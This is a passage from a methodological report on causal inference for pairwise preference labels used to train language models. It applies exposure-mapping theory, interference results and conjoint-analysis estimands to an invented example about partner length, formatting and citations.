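If the researcher instead records whether the other person is treated, the mapping is correct, and the effect is 1 under any assignment that gives each person some chance of both exposures. When the mapping is wrong, the effect can take almost any value, depending on the design. Two developers who use the same wrong summary of the partner in response pairs can therefore disagree about its effect if their designs differ, without either making an estimation error.

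Developers can make such disagreements easier to understand by describing the partners in their data. Aronow, Jang and Offer-Westort suggest reporting what an exposure contains in practice. In the example, a developer would report that 80% of long partners and 20% of short ones were formatted. If the data also support separate estimates for formatted and plain partners, an analyst could reweight two studies to the same mix of the two before comparing them.

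### Stability within the design

A weaker assumption than correct specification is sometimes enough for a causal reading. Aronow, Jang and Offer-Westort call it the no unmodeled revealable variation assumption, or NURVA. It states that for every unit i and every two assignments z and z′ that the design can actually produce,

if g_i(z) = g_i(z′), then y_i(z) = y_i(z′),

where g_i is the exposure mapping. The familiar stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), as they formulate it, demands the same of every feasible assignment, including those that the design never produces. SUTVA in this sense is simply correct specification.

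When a coin toss treats exactly one person in the household, each exposure corresponds to a single assignment, so nothing varies within an exposure and NURVA holds. SUTVA still fails, because a treated person would vote if the other were also treated, though this design never treats both. The effect of −1 is the result of treating a person under this coin toss, and the researcher cannot infer from it what would happen if both were treated.

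The same thing can happen with response pairs. Suppose the developer uses only long, formatted partners and short, plain ones. "Partner is long" then satisfies NURVA in the example, and the effect is 0.35 − 0.50 = −0.15. This is the causal effect of replacing one kind of partner with the other, but not the effect of length, because every long partner is also formatted. The data provide no information about long, plain partners. *Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (2026) states that observing one potential outcome does not reduce uncertainty about a different one unless the analyst adds a model of the outcomes.

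With all four kinds of partner in the pool, NURVA fails, and the effect of −0.07 is a difference between two mixtures. Aronow, Jang and Offer-Westort are more cautious than Sävje about such contrasts and say they are not in general causal effects of the exposures. The disagreement is partly about terminology. The −0.07 correctly predicts how much less often the focal response would win if the developer drew its partner from the long part of the pool rather than the short part, but not what would happen if someone lengthened a given partner and left its formatting alone.

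A developer can guarantee NURVA by using one fixed text for each exposure value and prompt, if nothing outside the pair affects the label. The contrast is then easy to interpret but applies only to the chosen texts. A varied pool of texts covers more cases, but the contrast averages over them. NURVA and SUTVA differ only about assignments that the design never produces, so no amount of data from one design can decide between them. To learn about long, plain partners, for example, the developer needs a design that includes them.

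### Large errors can cancel, shared errors cannot

Being right on average over repeated experiments is little comfort to someone who runs only one. An estimator is consistent if it settles on its target as the sample grows, and a misspecified mapping can prevent this. Sävje shows that the estimator's variance is at most

8k₁²k₂/n + 20k₁²k₂²(c̄_a + c̄_b) + 4(ē_a + ē_b + ū_a + ū_b).

The constant k₁ bounds the size of the outcomes and equals 1 for a preference label, while k₂ bounds 1/π_i(d). The first term shrinks as the number of units n grows. In the second term, c̄_d measures how strongly the exposures of different units depend on each other, and analysts can calculate it because they know the design.

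The last term comes from misspecification and depends on how specification errors vary together across pairs of units, rather than on how large they are. Sävje splits this dependence into two parts. The quantity ē_d covers errors that other units' exposures explain, and it is large only when two units' exposures each carry information about the other's outcome. The quantity ū_d covers any other dependence between the errors. In his example, a vaccine trial is large enough that it may bring about herd immunity. Knowing whether one household receives the vaccine barely helps predict whether herd immunity occurs, but if it does, everyone's risk of infection changes at once.

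If c̄_d, ē_d and ū_d all shrink towards zero as the sample grows, the estimator is consistent, even if the specification errors stay large. Bhadra and Schweinberger describe a related result by Leung that, in networks, consistency is possible even if a unit's outcome depends on distant units that the mapping ignores. Sävje concedes that, in general, no test can confirm the assumption of weak dependence. It is still much easier to believe than the claim that every specification error is exactly zero.

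The bound shows which quantities affect the error, but it is too loose to serve as a margin of error. For 1,000 comparisons with independent draws and equal chances of a long and a short partner, the first term alone allows a standard error as large as 0.126. In the invented example, the true standard error is 0.041. The Hájek estimator, which divides by the actual number of comparisons with each exposure instead of the expected number, reduces it to 0.031.

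### A thousand comparisons with long partners

The invented example makes it possible to see the effect of dependence alone. Take 1,000 comparisons in which the partner is long and the focal response cites no source. The analyst uses the share of wins to estimate the expected outcome of 0.39. Let m be the number of comparisons that share a single draw of the partner's formatting. For each draw, the partners are formatted with probability 0.8. The variance of the share is then

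(0.2315 + 0.0064m) / 1,000.

The average variance of a label given the partner's formatting is 0.8 × 0.35 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2315. The variance of the specification error is 0.8 × 0.04² + 0.2 × 0.16² = 0.0064.

An analyst who treats the comparisons as independent will report a standard error of about 0.015 whatever m is. The last column of the table shows how often the resulting 95% confidence interval would contain the true value of 0.39.

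| How often the developer draws the formatting | m | True standard error | Intervals containing 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For each comparison | 1 | 0.015 | about 95% |
| Once for each of ten batches | 100 | 0.030 | about 69% |
| Once for all comparisons | 1,000 | 0.081 | about 20% |

In all three rows, the specification error is −0.04 against a formatted partner and 0.16 against a plain one. These errors largely cancel when the developer draws formatting separately for each comparison, but they cannot cancel when a single draw applies to all comparisons.

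Collecting more comparisons doesn't help in the last row. With 100,000 comparisons and a single draw, the standard error would still be 0.080. The share of wins would settle near 0.35 if the partners were formatted and near 0.55 if they were plain, but never near 0.39. More draws do help, and if the developer spread the original 1,000 comparisons over 100 batches instead of ten, the standard error would fall to 0.017.

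### Where preference data share their errors

Reusing responses as partners creates shared errors, because whatever the summary omits about a partner affects every comparison that includes it. A little reuse increases the standard error only slightly. If each partner appears in four of the 1,000 comparisons, the formula gives a standard error of 0.016, compared with 0.015 without reuse. The two parts of the variance become equal only when each partner appears about 36 times. If a benchmark uses one response as the partner in every comparison, its results are specific to that response. Breaking rankings into pairs adds a further dependence that the formula leaves out. A ranking of four responses yields six labels, but the rater made one set of judgements, and some of the six labels follow from the others.

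Labels from the same rater can be linked through the rater's memory. A heavily formatted partner early in a session might make the rater less tolerant of formatting in every later pair. This influence runs only from earlier pairs to later labels, so it adds nothing to ē_d, which requires influence in both directions. It does add to ū_d, because the same earlier partner can affect two later labels. If the dataset contains many short sessions, each label's error is linked to the errors of only a tiny fraction of the other labels, so these links do not threaten consistency.

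Raters also differ in taste. Sävje treats the units as fixed and only the assignment as random, so a rater's dislike of formatting is a feature of the units. This is reasonable if the analyst wants to describe these particular raters. If the aim is to describe raters in general, each rater is a draw from a larger group, and all of a rater's labels reflect the same taste. A thousand labels from five raters therefore provide little information about other raters, even though they measure those five well.

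Batches from a single model version are probably the most serious case, since a version tends to have a consistent style. If one version writes all the long partners, its style affects every comparison, as herd immunity affects every household. The developer can adapt Sävje's remedies for such cases by drawing partners from many versions, so that no single style dominates, or by fixing one version and restricting the claim to it. If that version always formats its long answers, the target becomes 0.35 rather than 0.39, and 1,000 comparisons estimate it with a standard error of 0.015.

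Whether errors are shared thus depends partly on which models the estimate is meant to describe. Wang and colleagues used responses from 17 models. If they drew the models at random for each prompt, the draws are separate, and the estimates describe that pool with high precision. But the same data amount to only 17 draws if the question is about models that developers might use next year. If each model always or never formatted its long responses, with the probabilities and chances from the invented example, the standard error for those future models could not fall much below 0.019, even with all 40,476 comparisons.

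Counting both responses in each pair as units does not add information. Under forced choice, one label is always 1 minus the other, so 1,000 comparisons produce 2,000 rows but only 1,000 observations. If the analyst records both responses' features in each row, the specification errors in the two rows are exact opposites. Software that treats the rows as independent will report standard errors about 29% too small.

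### Margins of error under misspecification

Aronow and Samii proposed a variance estimator that, on average, never understates the true variance when the mapping is correct. Sävje shows that it can understate the variance on average when the mapping is wrong, because the analyst cannot observe how the specification errors depend on each other. NURVA would be enough to restore the guarantee, because it rules out specification errors under the design actually used, and the calculation involves only that design.

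Without NURVA, Sävje suggests keeping the simple mapping for the estimate and using knowledge of likely dependence only to calculate its variance. The analyst allows for dependence between any two units whose errors might be related. For preference data, this means grouping comparisons by rater, reused response and model version, and treating only the groups as independent. The analyst needs to know which comparisons might share a style, but doesn't need to identify the style.

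Even a correct standard error may not justify the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side. Sävje's proof that the normal approximation remains valid assumes that specification errors are negligible relative to the sample size, which is a far stronger condition than weak dependence. He offers Chebyshev's inequality as a last resort, which guarantees 95% coverage for any distribution but extends the interval to 4.47 standard errors on either side. In the example with ten batches, the margin around an expected outcome of 0.39 would be about 0.13 instead of about 0.06.

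None of these methods helps when all the comparisons depend on a single draw. Grouping by model version then leaves one group, which contains no information about how much the result would vary between versions. The developer has to collect data from more versions or limit the claim to the version in use.

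## Effects of a response's own features, averaged over partners

Many questions about preference labels concern the focal response itself, such as whether citing a source makes it more likely to win. An analyst can answer these without describing the partner, as long as the feature is independent of which partner the response is paired with. The surest way to achieve this is to write two versions of the focal response, one with the source and one without, and toss a coin for each comparison to decide which version the rater sees.

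### Randomising the feature and ignoring the partner

The focal response has probability y(w, p) of being chosen against partner p, where w is 1 if the focal response cites a source and 0 if it doesn't. The own effect of citing a source against that partner is y(1, p) − y(0, p). In the invented example, this effect is 0.12 against a plain partner and 0.02 against a formatted one, so the effect of citing a source has no single value until the partners are specified.

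Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens (2017), in *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference*, address the same ambiguity in experiments generally. They take the effect of changing one unit's treatment while holding all other units' treatments fixed, average it over all units, and then average again over every assignment the experiment could have produced. They call the result the expected average treatment effect. Without interference, it equals the ordinary average treatment effect.

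Their paper does not discuss preference labels, so the application to pairs here is again a derivation. For a given focal response, the expected average treatment effect becomes

Σ Pr(p) × [y(1, p) − y(0, p)],

where the sum runs over all partners and Pr(p) is the probability of drawing partner p. To estimate it, the analyst takes the share of wins with the source and subtracts the share of wins without it. The first share averages y(1, p) over the partners that the version with the source happened to meet, and the second averages y(0, p) over the partners that the other version met. Because a coin decided which version appeared, both versions face the same partner distribution, and the difference between the two shares is, in expectation, the sum above. Nothing in this argument depends on what p contains. Partners can differ in length, formatting, tone or something nobody has thought to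 measure.

In the invented example, half of all partners are formatted. The focal response wins 49.5% of comparisons when it cites a source and 42.5% when it doesn't. The difference of 0.07 is halfway between the effects against the two kinds of partner, 0.12 and 0.02. The weights Pr(p) are never negative and sum to one, so the difference is a convex average of the effects against each kind of partner. If citing a source helps against every partner, this average can't be negative.

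Sävje and colleagues also prove that the usual estimators converge to this average as the sample grows, even if nobody knows which units affect which. When independent coin tosses assign the treatments, the main condition is that the fraction of the sample with which a typical unit shares influences approaches zero. Response pairs satisfy this condition easily, because a response shares influences only with its partner and, at most, the other responses in the same session.

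The average describes what happens when one response changes and the others stay as they are, not what would happen if every response cited a source. Sävje and colleagues distinguish their average from the contrast between treating everyone and treating no one. Under forced choice, half of all responses win whatever they contain, so that contrast is exactly zero for every feature, even those that raters care about a great deal.

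### The same average in conjoint experiments

Market researchers have run experiments of this form, called conjoint experiments, since the 1970s, and political scientists have adopted them more recently. Respondents choose between profiles, such as job applicants or immigrants, whose attributes the researcher has randomised. In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014) asked 311 people to judge pairs of fictional presidential candidates who varied in eight attributes, including religion, profession, income and age. These attributes allow 186,624 different candidates, so the 1,733 pairs that respondents judged were far too few to estimate the outcome for each possible pair.

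They proposed a summary instead, the average marginal component effect (AMCE). For an attribute that can change from t₀ to t₁, and with two profiles in each choice, their formula in lighter notation is

AMCE(t₁, t₀) = Σ E[Y(t₁, t, t′) − Y(t₀, t, t′)] × p(t, t′).

Here t stands for the profile's remaining attributes and t′ for all the attributes of the competing profile. Y equals 1 if the respondent chooses the profile, E averages over respondents, and p(t, t′) is the probability of t and t′ occurring together. The sum covers every combination of t and t′ that can occur with both t₁ and t₀.

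The competing profile, t′, is the same in both terms inside the brackets, so each difference is the effect of changing one attribute with the competitor fixed. The sum averages these differences over all possible competitors. If the profiles are responses, this is the average from the coin-toss experiment, also averaged over raters and the focal response's other features.

The AMCE averages over all the other attributes, including those of the other profile in the pair, as *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (Goplerud, Imai and Pashley, 2022) states explicitly. This averaging over competitors is easy to miss. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) starts from a mean outcome that already averages over the competing profile, so the competitor never appears in its formula for the AMCE.

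Hainmueller and colleagues prove that a simple difference in means estimates the AMCE without bias if the attribute is independent of both the rest of its own profile and the competing profile. They need no model of how people choose, but they assume that neither earlier pairs nor the order of the two profiles affects the choice.

The attribute may also depend on other attributes of its own profile, provided the analyst compares profiles that match on those other attributes and then averages the results. In one experiment on immigration, for example, only immigrants with at least two years of college could have a highly skilled occupation, so the analyst has to compare occupations among immigrants with the same education. Among matching profiles, the attribute still has to be independent of the competing profile.

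A coin toss guarantees that independence, but it doesn't isolate the effect of adding the source. If a model also lengthens the response when it adds the source, the coin toss randomises both changes together. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) argues that many conjoint experiments identify some causal quantity whichever attributes the researcher includes, and that the hard part is interpreting it. If an experiment shows a candidate's race but not their party, respondents may guess the party from the race, and the estimated effect of race then includes the effect of that guess. Raters of responses see the full text, but they can still make guesses from it, for example by taking a citation as a sign of accuracy without opening the source.

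### Apparent moderation by the partner's length

Suppose citing a source adds 0.07 on average, and the analyst splits the comparisons by the partner's recorded length to see when a source helps most. Citing a source adds 0.10 against short partners and 0.04 against long ones, so a long partner appears to reduce the benefit.

In the example, length has nothing to do with it. The two averages differ only because long partners are more often formatted:

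- Short partners: 0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.10
- Long partners: 0.2 × 0.12 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.04

Both figures are correct averages of own effects. An analyst who wants to know how much a source helps against the long partners in this pool can report 0.04, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the partner's length causes the 0.06 gap.

Hainmueller and colleagues define the interaction between two attributes of a single profile as the change in one attribute's effect when the other attribute changes and everything else stays the same. If this definition is extended to the focal response's source and the partner's length, the interaction is exactly zero in the example, because lengthening a partner without changing its formatting does not change the source's effect. Splitting the sample by one attribute would recover this interaction in a conjoint experiment that randomises every attribute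 independently, but splitting a pool of whole texts by length does not. The developer would have to write a long and a short version of each partner with the same layout.

Formatting might matter in this way because of salience. Fu and Li (2025), in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, model a choice as a weighted sum of attributes and use this term for the way the weights shift with context. Headings and bold type could draw the rater's attention to layout, leaving less weight for the source. Fu and Li predict that an attribute's effect will shrink, and may even reverse, as the number of attributes grows, and they report support from existing data and new preregistered experiments. Two real responses differ in many more ways than two conjoint profiles do, so an effect measured on pairs that differ in only a few respects may be larger than the effect on ordinary pairs.

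Sampling noise is a separate problem. Wang, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments*, warn that researchers can end up explaining subgroup differences that are not statistically meaningful, and that conjoint studies often have too little data to detect interactions reliably. In the invented example, an estimated average effect of 0.07 would reach 1.96 standard errors at about 780 independent comparisons, while an estimated gap of 0.06 between short and long partners would need about 4,200. Many preference datasets are larger than that, so the gap could be statistically significant in them, but it would still not be an effect of length.

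### When the feature predicts the partner

Most preference data don't come from randomized experiments. Suppose all partners are short, but 80% are formatted when the focal response cites a source and 20% when it doesn't.

| Focal response | Chance against a plain partner | Chance against a formatted partner | Share of partners that are formatted | Overall chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
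| Cites a source | 0.62 | 0.32 | 80% | 0.38 |
| Cites no source | 0.50 | 0.30 | 20% | 0.46 |

The difference is −0.08, although citing a source helps against both kinds of partner. The own effect, averaged over the partners that the citing responses faced, contributes 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.04. The remaining −0.12 arises because citing responses faced formatted partners more often. If raters ignored sources completely, the difference would be −0.12.

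An analyst could calculate all the exposure probabilities correctly and still get −0.08, because that is the expected exposure effect when the exposure is "cites a source". Sävje and colleagues call this the average distributional shift effect. It can differ from zero even when no unit's own treatment has any effect, because it combines a change in the unit's treatment with a change in the treatments around it. It equals the effect of the unit's own treatment, averaged over partners, if that treatment is independent of the others, which is why the coin toss matters so much.

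Developers can create this dependence without deliberately choosing partners. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that in most cases the two responses are independent only given the prompt. A request for a literature review tends to produce sources and headings in both responses, while a request for a joke produces neither. So even if the model writes the two responses to each prompt separately, responses with sources will tend to have partners with headings when the data are pooled across prompts.

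Standing instructions to the model have the same effect. Suppose a developer samples both responses under a "report" setting in half of the comparisons and under a "chat" setting in the other half. To keep to the numbers above, consider only comparisons in which the focal response is short and plain and the partner is short and cites no source, and suppose these comparisons are also split equally between the settings. Under the report setting, 80% of focal responses cite a source and 80% of partners are formatted, while under the chat setting both figures are 20%. The two responses are independent within each setting. But in the pooled data, 68% of partners are formatted when the focal response cites a source and 32% when it doesn't, and the difference in the chance of winning is −0.02.

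The analyst can fix this by comparing within each setting. This gives 0.04 under the report setting and 0.10 under the chat setting, which average 0.07. The same approach works for prompts if each prompt has enough comparisons, or if the analyst can group prompts so that the two responses are independent within each group.

Two problems can remain when responses are compared within a prompt and setting. If the model generates the citations itself, the responses that cite a source may also be more careful, which confounds the effect of the source with the focal response's quality. The choice of pairs can also make the partner depend on the source. If a developer matches responses that an existing reward model scores about equally, and that model gives higher scores to responses with sources, then adding a source to the focal response pairs it with a stronger partner. Randomly assigning the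 source after both responses are written and paired avoids both problems.

However, the coin flip that decides whether a response gets a source must not affect whether its partner has one. Many natural designs break this condition by putting the source in exactly one of the two responses. Sävje and colleagues call this paired randomisation and find that it cannot separate a unit's own effect from its partner's if paired units affect each other. Take two copies of the short, plain response in the example and add a source to one of them. The copy with the source wins 62% of the time and the other wins 38%, a difference of 0.24. The own effect is only 0.12, since the response would win half the time against an identical copy. The difference is twice as large because the copy without a source also faces a partner that has one.

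In general, this design estimates the own effect minus the partner effect. Under forced choice, the two effects have opposite signs, so subtracting one from the other adds their magnitudes. In other settings they can cancel. Sävje and colleagues give the example of an experiment that always treats the same number of units, where each unit's outcome equals the total number treated. Treating one more unit would raise every outcome by one, but the estimate is always zero.

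A separate coin toss for each response solves the problem. Citing copies would then win 56% of the time and the others 44%, and the difference is the correct 0.12. If the developer has already collected comparisons in which exactly one copy cites the source, subtracting 50% from the citing copy's win rate also gives 0.12, as long as the copies are otherwise identical and their positions on the screen are random.

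### What the average says about raters' preferences

A positive average effect, even from a perfect experiment, does not mean that most raters like the feature. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, object that political scientists often interpret the AMCE as a majority preference. They show that it can point opposite to the majority's true preference, even if every respondent chooses rationally.

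This can happen because the average mixes the direction of a preference with its intensity. Suppose each response either does or doesn't cite a source, use bullet points and have a friendly tone. All eight combinations are equally common, the developer draws the two responses independently, and identical responses each win half the time. There are three raters. Anna prefers any response with a source to any response without one. Ben and Carla judge by tone and bullet points, and consider the source only when the two responses match on both, in which case they prefer the one without a source.

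| Rater | Chance of choosing a response with a source | Chance of choosing a response without one | Own effect of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Ben | 0.4375 | 0.5625 | −0.125 |
| Carla | 0.4375 | 0.5625 | −0.125 |
| Average | 0.542 | 0.458 | 0.083 |

The average effect is positive even though two of the three raters would rather have no source. "Intensity" here means how often the feature decides a rater's choice, not how strongly the rater feels, and it depends on what else varies in the pool. If the developer showed only pairs of responses that differ in whether they have a source, and are otherwise identical, Anna would choose the response with the source, and Ben and Carla would choose the other. The average own effect would then be −0.167, although only the partners, and not the raters' preferences, differ between the two experiments.

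In *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*, Bansak and colleagues accept that the AMCE combines direction and intensity, but argue that this makes it useful. Election researchers usually want to know how an attribute changes a candidate's expected share of the vote, which the AMCE measures. The ordinary average treatment effect also combines direction and intensity, so a drug can be beneficial on average even if it slightly harms most patients. They also give an example in which the majority's preference would be a poor guide. Most voters are right-handed and might prefer a right-handed candidate, all else being equal. Even if that majority were very large, handedness would hardly affect any election because candidates differ in ways that matter much more, and the AMCE would be close to zero.

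The reply is persuasive for questions about how often a response wins. If the developer wants to know how a source changes a response's win rate against this pool, 0.083 is the right answer and the two-to-one majority is irrelevant. But the reply does not justify the claim that "raters prefer responses with sources", which is false for two of the three raters. The objection and the reply are compatible, and most errors come from reports that estimate the change in win rate but describe it as what raters prefer.

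The same issue has come up in work on language models. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar cite a result that averaging over hidden differences between raters amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points according to its place in every voter's ranking. They caution that the count's results may be counterintuitive. Bansak and colleagues show that the AMCE is proportional to a difference in generalised Borda scores if the researcher draws the two profiles independently. In the example, a source moves a response up an average of four places out of eight in Anna's ranking and down one place in each of the others.

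Estimating the share of raters who prefer a feature is much harder than estimating the feature's average effect. Bansak and colleagues consider it essentially infeasible with conjoint data of the usual size, because each respondent judges too few pairs, and they recommend a different design. For a feature that a developer can add or remove, the obvious candidate is a design that shows raters pairs differing only in that feature. Each rater would judge several such pairs, because raters don't always repeat their choices.

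An intermediate option is to estimate the average separately for each group of raters. Hainmueller and colleagues show that this needs no further assumptions if the researcher records the raters' characteristics before the raters see any profiles. The analyst must still know which characteristics matter. Goplerud and colleagues remove that requirement by using a statistical model to find groups of respondents with similar patterns of effects. They applied it to an experiment in which 1,407 Americans chose between pairs of immigrants. On average, the immigrants' country of origin had little effect, except that being from Iraq made an immigrant less likely to be chosen. The model identified a group of respondents with relatively high prejudice who appeared to discriminate against immigrants from non-European countries more generally.

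## Effects of the partner's features, and when their sign is misleading

Randomizing the focal response's source lets the analyst ignore everything about the partner. But the partner's features are rarely randomized, so an analyst who compares long partners with short ones also compares whatever else tends to accompany length.

In the invented example, a focal response without a source is 0.05 more likely to win against a long partner than against a short one with the same formatting. Yet it wins 39% of its comparisons with long partners and 46% of those with short ones. An analyst who relied on this difference of −0.07 would conclude that long partners are harder to beat because raters like length, when these raters slightly dislike it. A developer who believed the analyst might train a model to pad its answers.

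This is a sign reversal, meaning that the contrast between the two exposures has the opposite sign to every individual effect the analyst wanted it to summarise. More data would not help, because the Horvitz–Thompson estimator is unbiased for the expected exposure effect, whose true value is −0.07.

### Splitting the contrast in two

Imagine shortening every long partner without touching its formatting. Since 80% of these partners are formatted, the focal response would now win with probability 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.34. Inserting this figure into the contrast gives

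0.39 − 0.46 = (0.39 − 0.34) + (0.34 − 0.46) = 0.05 − 0.12 = −0.07.

The 0.05 is the effect of length with each partner's formatting held fixed. The −0.12 comes entirely from formatting. It is the difference between short partners of which 80% are formatted and short partners of which 20% are, so it equals the effect of formatting times the gap between the shares, −0.20 × (0.80 − 0.20). Any gap above 25 percentage points would make the sum of the two terms negative.

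Leung (2024) gives the general version of this split in *Causal Interpretation of Estimands Defined by Exposure Mappings*, since revised as *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects Using Exposure Contrasts*. He studies people in networks and does not discuss preference labels. His results carry over if each yes-or-no feature of the partner replaces one person's treatment, because the proofs need only a list of yes-or-no variables, an outcome that depends on them, and an assignment unrelated to how the outcome would respond. This extension and all the examples about partners below are this report's own derivations.

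Let y(r, o) be the focal response's chance against a partner with recorded features r and omitted features o. The contrast between exposures a and b is then

E[y(a, o) | a] − E[y(b, o) | b] = E[y(a, o) − y(b, o) | a] + B,

where B = E[y(b, o) | a] − E[y(b, o) | b],

and E[· | a] averages over the omitted features of partners with exposure a. The average of y(a, o) − y(b, o) is a convex average of the effects of the recorded features, so it has the right sign whenever those effects share one. B is the bias, and Leung likens it to omitted variable bias, the error in a regression that leaves out a cause related to one of the causes it includes.

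The formula assumes that exposure b completely determines the recorded features. "Has no headings" meets this assumption, but "is short" covers answers of 20 words as well as answers of 150, so it meets the assumption only if raters treat all short partners alike.

### A reversal under randomisation

Random assignment does not prevent sign reversals. Leung shows this with an example of two people. Each person's outcome rises by 1 if they are treated and by 2 if the other person is treated. The researcher tosses a coin to decide which of them to treat. The treated person's outcome is 1 and the untreated person's is 2, so the contrast is −1, even though treatment raises the treated person's own outcome by 1. The contrast would also be −1 in a large sample of identical pairs.

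The contrast in this example works out as

1 + 2 × (p₁ − p₀),

where p₁ is the chance that the other person is treated when this one is, and p₀ is the chance that the other person is treated when this one is not. Treating exactly one person makes p₁ = 0 and p₀ = 1, which gives −1. A separate coin toss for each person makes the two chances equal and gives 1, the correct effect.

This has the same form as 0.05 − 0.20 × (0.80 − 0.20), but in Leung's example both effects are positive and the treatments never occur together. In the example with partners, length and formatting have opposite effects and usually occur together. An analyst therefore can't rule out a reversal just because all the features seem to work in the same direction.

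Leung attributes the reversal to two conditions, and removing either one restores the sign. A person's own treatment does not capture everything that affects the outcome, and the two treatments depend on each other. For partners, the reversal therefore requires that raters react to a feature the mapping omits and that this feature vary with the recorded one. Ordinary preference data probably meet both conditions much of the time, since raters notice more than any short summary records, and a model that writes long responses often adds headings too.

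The contrast is also the average difference between the focal response's chance of being preferred over a long partner and its chance of being preferred over a short one, when both partners are picked at random from the pool.

| Long partner | Short partner | Share of picks | Difference in the focal response's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatted | Plain | 64% | −0.15 |
| Formatted | Formatted | 16% | 0.05 |
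| Plain | Plain | 16% | 0.05 |
| Plain | Formatted | 4% | 0.25 |

Only 32% of the picks change length alone, and each of these gives 0.05. The negative sign comes entirely from the row where the long partner is formatted and the short one is plain.

### When omitted features leave the sign alone

B is zero if the recorded features are independent of the omitted ones. The contrast is therefore 0.05 in a pool where long and short partners are formatted equally often.

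The recorded features can depend on each other without biasing the estimate of their joint effect. Suppose the analyst records length and formatting and compares long, formatted partners with short, plain ones. The result, −0.15, is the joint effect of the two features if nothing the analyst left out, such as accuracy or tone, also differs between the two groups. In a pool of ordinary responses, something probably does differ, because the models that write long, formatted answers are unlikely to match the others in accuracy and tone. A developer can remove the difference by randomly choosing which finished partners get headings, provided the edit changes nothing else.

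Leung also gives a condition that allows any amount of dependence. It requires the smallest effect of the recorded features to be larger than the largest effect of the omitted ones. B is the difference between two averages of the same quantity, y(b, o), so it cannot exceed the largest change that the omitted features could produce. If every recorded effect is larger than that change, B is too small to reverse the sign. Sobel had noted a version of this in 2006, for the effect of a unit's own treatment in housing experiments.

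The condition fails when the analyst records length and omits formatting, since 0.05 is less than 0.20, but it holds when the analyst records formatting and omits length. In that case, the focal response's chance of being preferred is 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.34 against formatted partners and 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.51 against plain ones. The contrast of −0.17 understates the true effect of −0.20 but has the right sign. This would be true of the sign in any pool of these four kinds of partner, because omitting length can shift the contrast by at most 0.05. An analyst who can record only one feature should therefore record the one raters care about most.

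Real style features are unlikely to meet this condition, because everything else about the partner, including its accuracy, tone and completeness, can change at once. The condition must also hold for every prompt, focal response and rater, so a single rater who doesn't care about headings is enough to violate it. Leung suggests vaccines as a plausible case, since a person's own dose often protects them more than other people's doses do. A partner's accuracy might seem the closest equivalent here, but correctness does not always dominate style either. In experiments by Tripathi and colleagues, an assertive tone sometimes outweighed compliance with the instructions.

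### Counting the partner's features

An analyst might count several features instead of recording one, giving a partner one point each for headings, lists and bold type. Suppose headings lower the focal response's chance by 0.03, bold type by 0.04 and lists by 0.15, whatever else the partner contains. Suppose the partners come from two models, one that always uses lists but never headings or bold type, and one that always uses headings and bold type.

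Partners with a tally of 1 lower the focal response's chance of being preferred by 0.15, and partners with a tally of 2 lower it by only 0.07. Going from 1 to 2 therefore appears to raise the chance by 0.08, although each of the three features lowers it. This happens because partners with a tally of 1 have lists, which lower the chance most, while partners with a tally of 2 have headings and bold type instead.

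A comparison of this kind switches several features at once. In an ordered comparison, the partner with the higher count has every feature the other has, plus at least one more. If each feature lowers the focal response's chance, an ordered comparison can only be negative, while a switching comparison can have either sign. Leung shows that contrasts between counts generally mix ordered and switching comparisons, and borrows the labels "clean" and "forbidden" from a similar problem in studies that compare groups over time. A comparison between vaccinating 75% and 25% of a population can also have either sign, even if everyone benefits whenever one more person gets a dose, because the smaller programme might reach the people with the most contacts.

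His main result for counts is that the switching comparisons disappear when the treatments are independent of each other. The contrast between a higher and a lower count is then a convex average of ordered comparisons, however the treatments affect the outcome. Auerbach and colleagues reach a related conclusion for a simpler model, in which the weights on the individual spillovers are never negative, so if the spillovers all have the same sign, the contrast has that sign too.

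If each of the three features appears in half of all partners, independently of the other two, then partners with a tally of 1 are equally likely to have headings, lists or bold type. Adding one of the two missing features at random to each of these partners produces each of the three possible pairs a third of the time, as among the partners in the pool with a tally of 2. The contrast between 2 and 1 is therefore the average effect of adding a feature to a partner, which is −(0.03 + 0.04 + 0.15) / 3, or about −0.073. When some features are more common than others, adding one at random no longer reproduces the pool's mix of combinations, but Leung uses a theorem that Efron published in 1965 to show that a suitable way of matching partners always exists.

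It is enough for the features to be independent after the analyst controls for something like the prompt. Leung describes how this could happen without an experiment. If people decide whether to take up a treatment based on shared public information and their own private information, their decisions are independent given the public information. The features of a response are not independent given the prompt, because one model produces them all in sequence, and a heading makes a list beneath it more likely.

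Developers who want to use a tally should therefore add the features to finished partners themselves, with a separate coin toss for each feature. Balancing the features more neatly, for example by giving every partner either lists alone or headings and bold type, would recreate the reversal above. Leung sees his result as a reason to prefer independent assignment over designs that introduce correlation, because independence keeps the interpretation valid even if the mapping is wrong.

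#### Comparisons with zero, and formatting levels

Without independence, an analyst can still compare each tally with zero. A partner with a tally of zero has no headings, lists or bold type, so moving from zero to any other tally only adds features, and every such comparison is ordered. In the example with two models, with some unformatted partners added to the pool, the contrast with zero is −0.15 for a tally of 1 and −0.07 for a tally of 2, and both signs are correct. Subtracting the first figure from the second gives the misleading 0.08 again, so the analyst should not treat the two as steps on a scale. Features outside the tally can still bias the comparison with zero if they vary with the tally.

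Another design comes from trials that assign each village or school a treatment probability and then treat each person there with that probability. Leung proves that the contrast between a high and a low probability is a convex average of ordered comparisons, with no restriction on who affects whom. For partners, a developer could assign each text to a heavy or a light setting, then add each formatting feature with probability 0.8 if heavy and 0.2 if light.

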